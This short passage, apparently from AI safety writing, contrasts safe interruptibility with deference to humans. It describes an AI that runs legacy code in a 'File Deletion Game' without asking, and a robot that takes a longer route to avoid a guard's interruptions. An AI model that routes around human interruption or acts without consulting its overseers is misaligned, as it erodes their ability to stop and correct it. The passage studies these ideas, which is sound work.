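An agent can be safely interruptible without deferring to the human, because the definition doesn't require it to ask before acting. In the File Deletion Game, the AI's best response to the human is to run legacy code without asking. If the AI repeats this policy in a long series of independent games, the policy is safely interruptible under any interruption scheme, because every optimal policy is.

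An agent can also defer without being safely interruptible. Suppose a robot always waits when a rational human might know better, because it wants the best outcome for her. At the checkpoint, it learns nothing about what she wants from the guard's stops, and they only lower the reward. So the robot would take the long route to avoid him, although the short route is better without interruptions.
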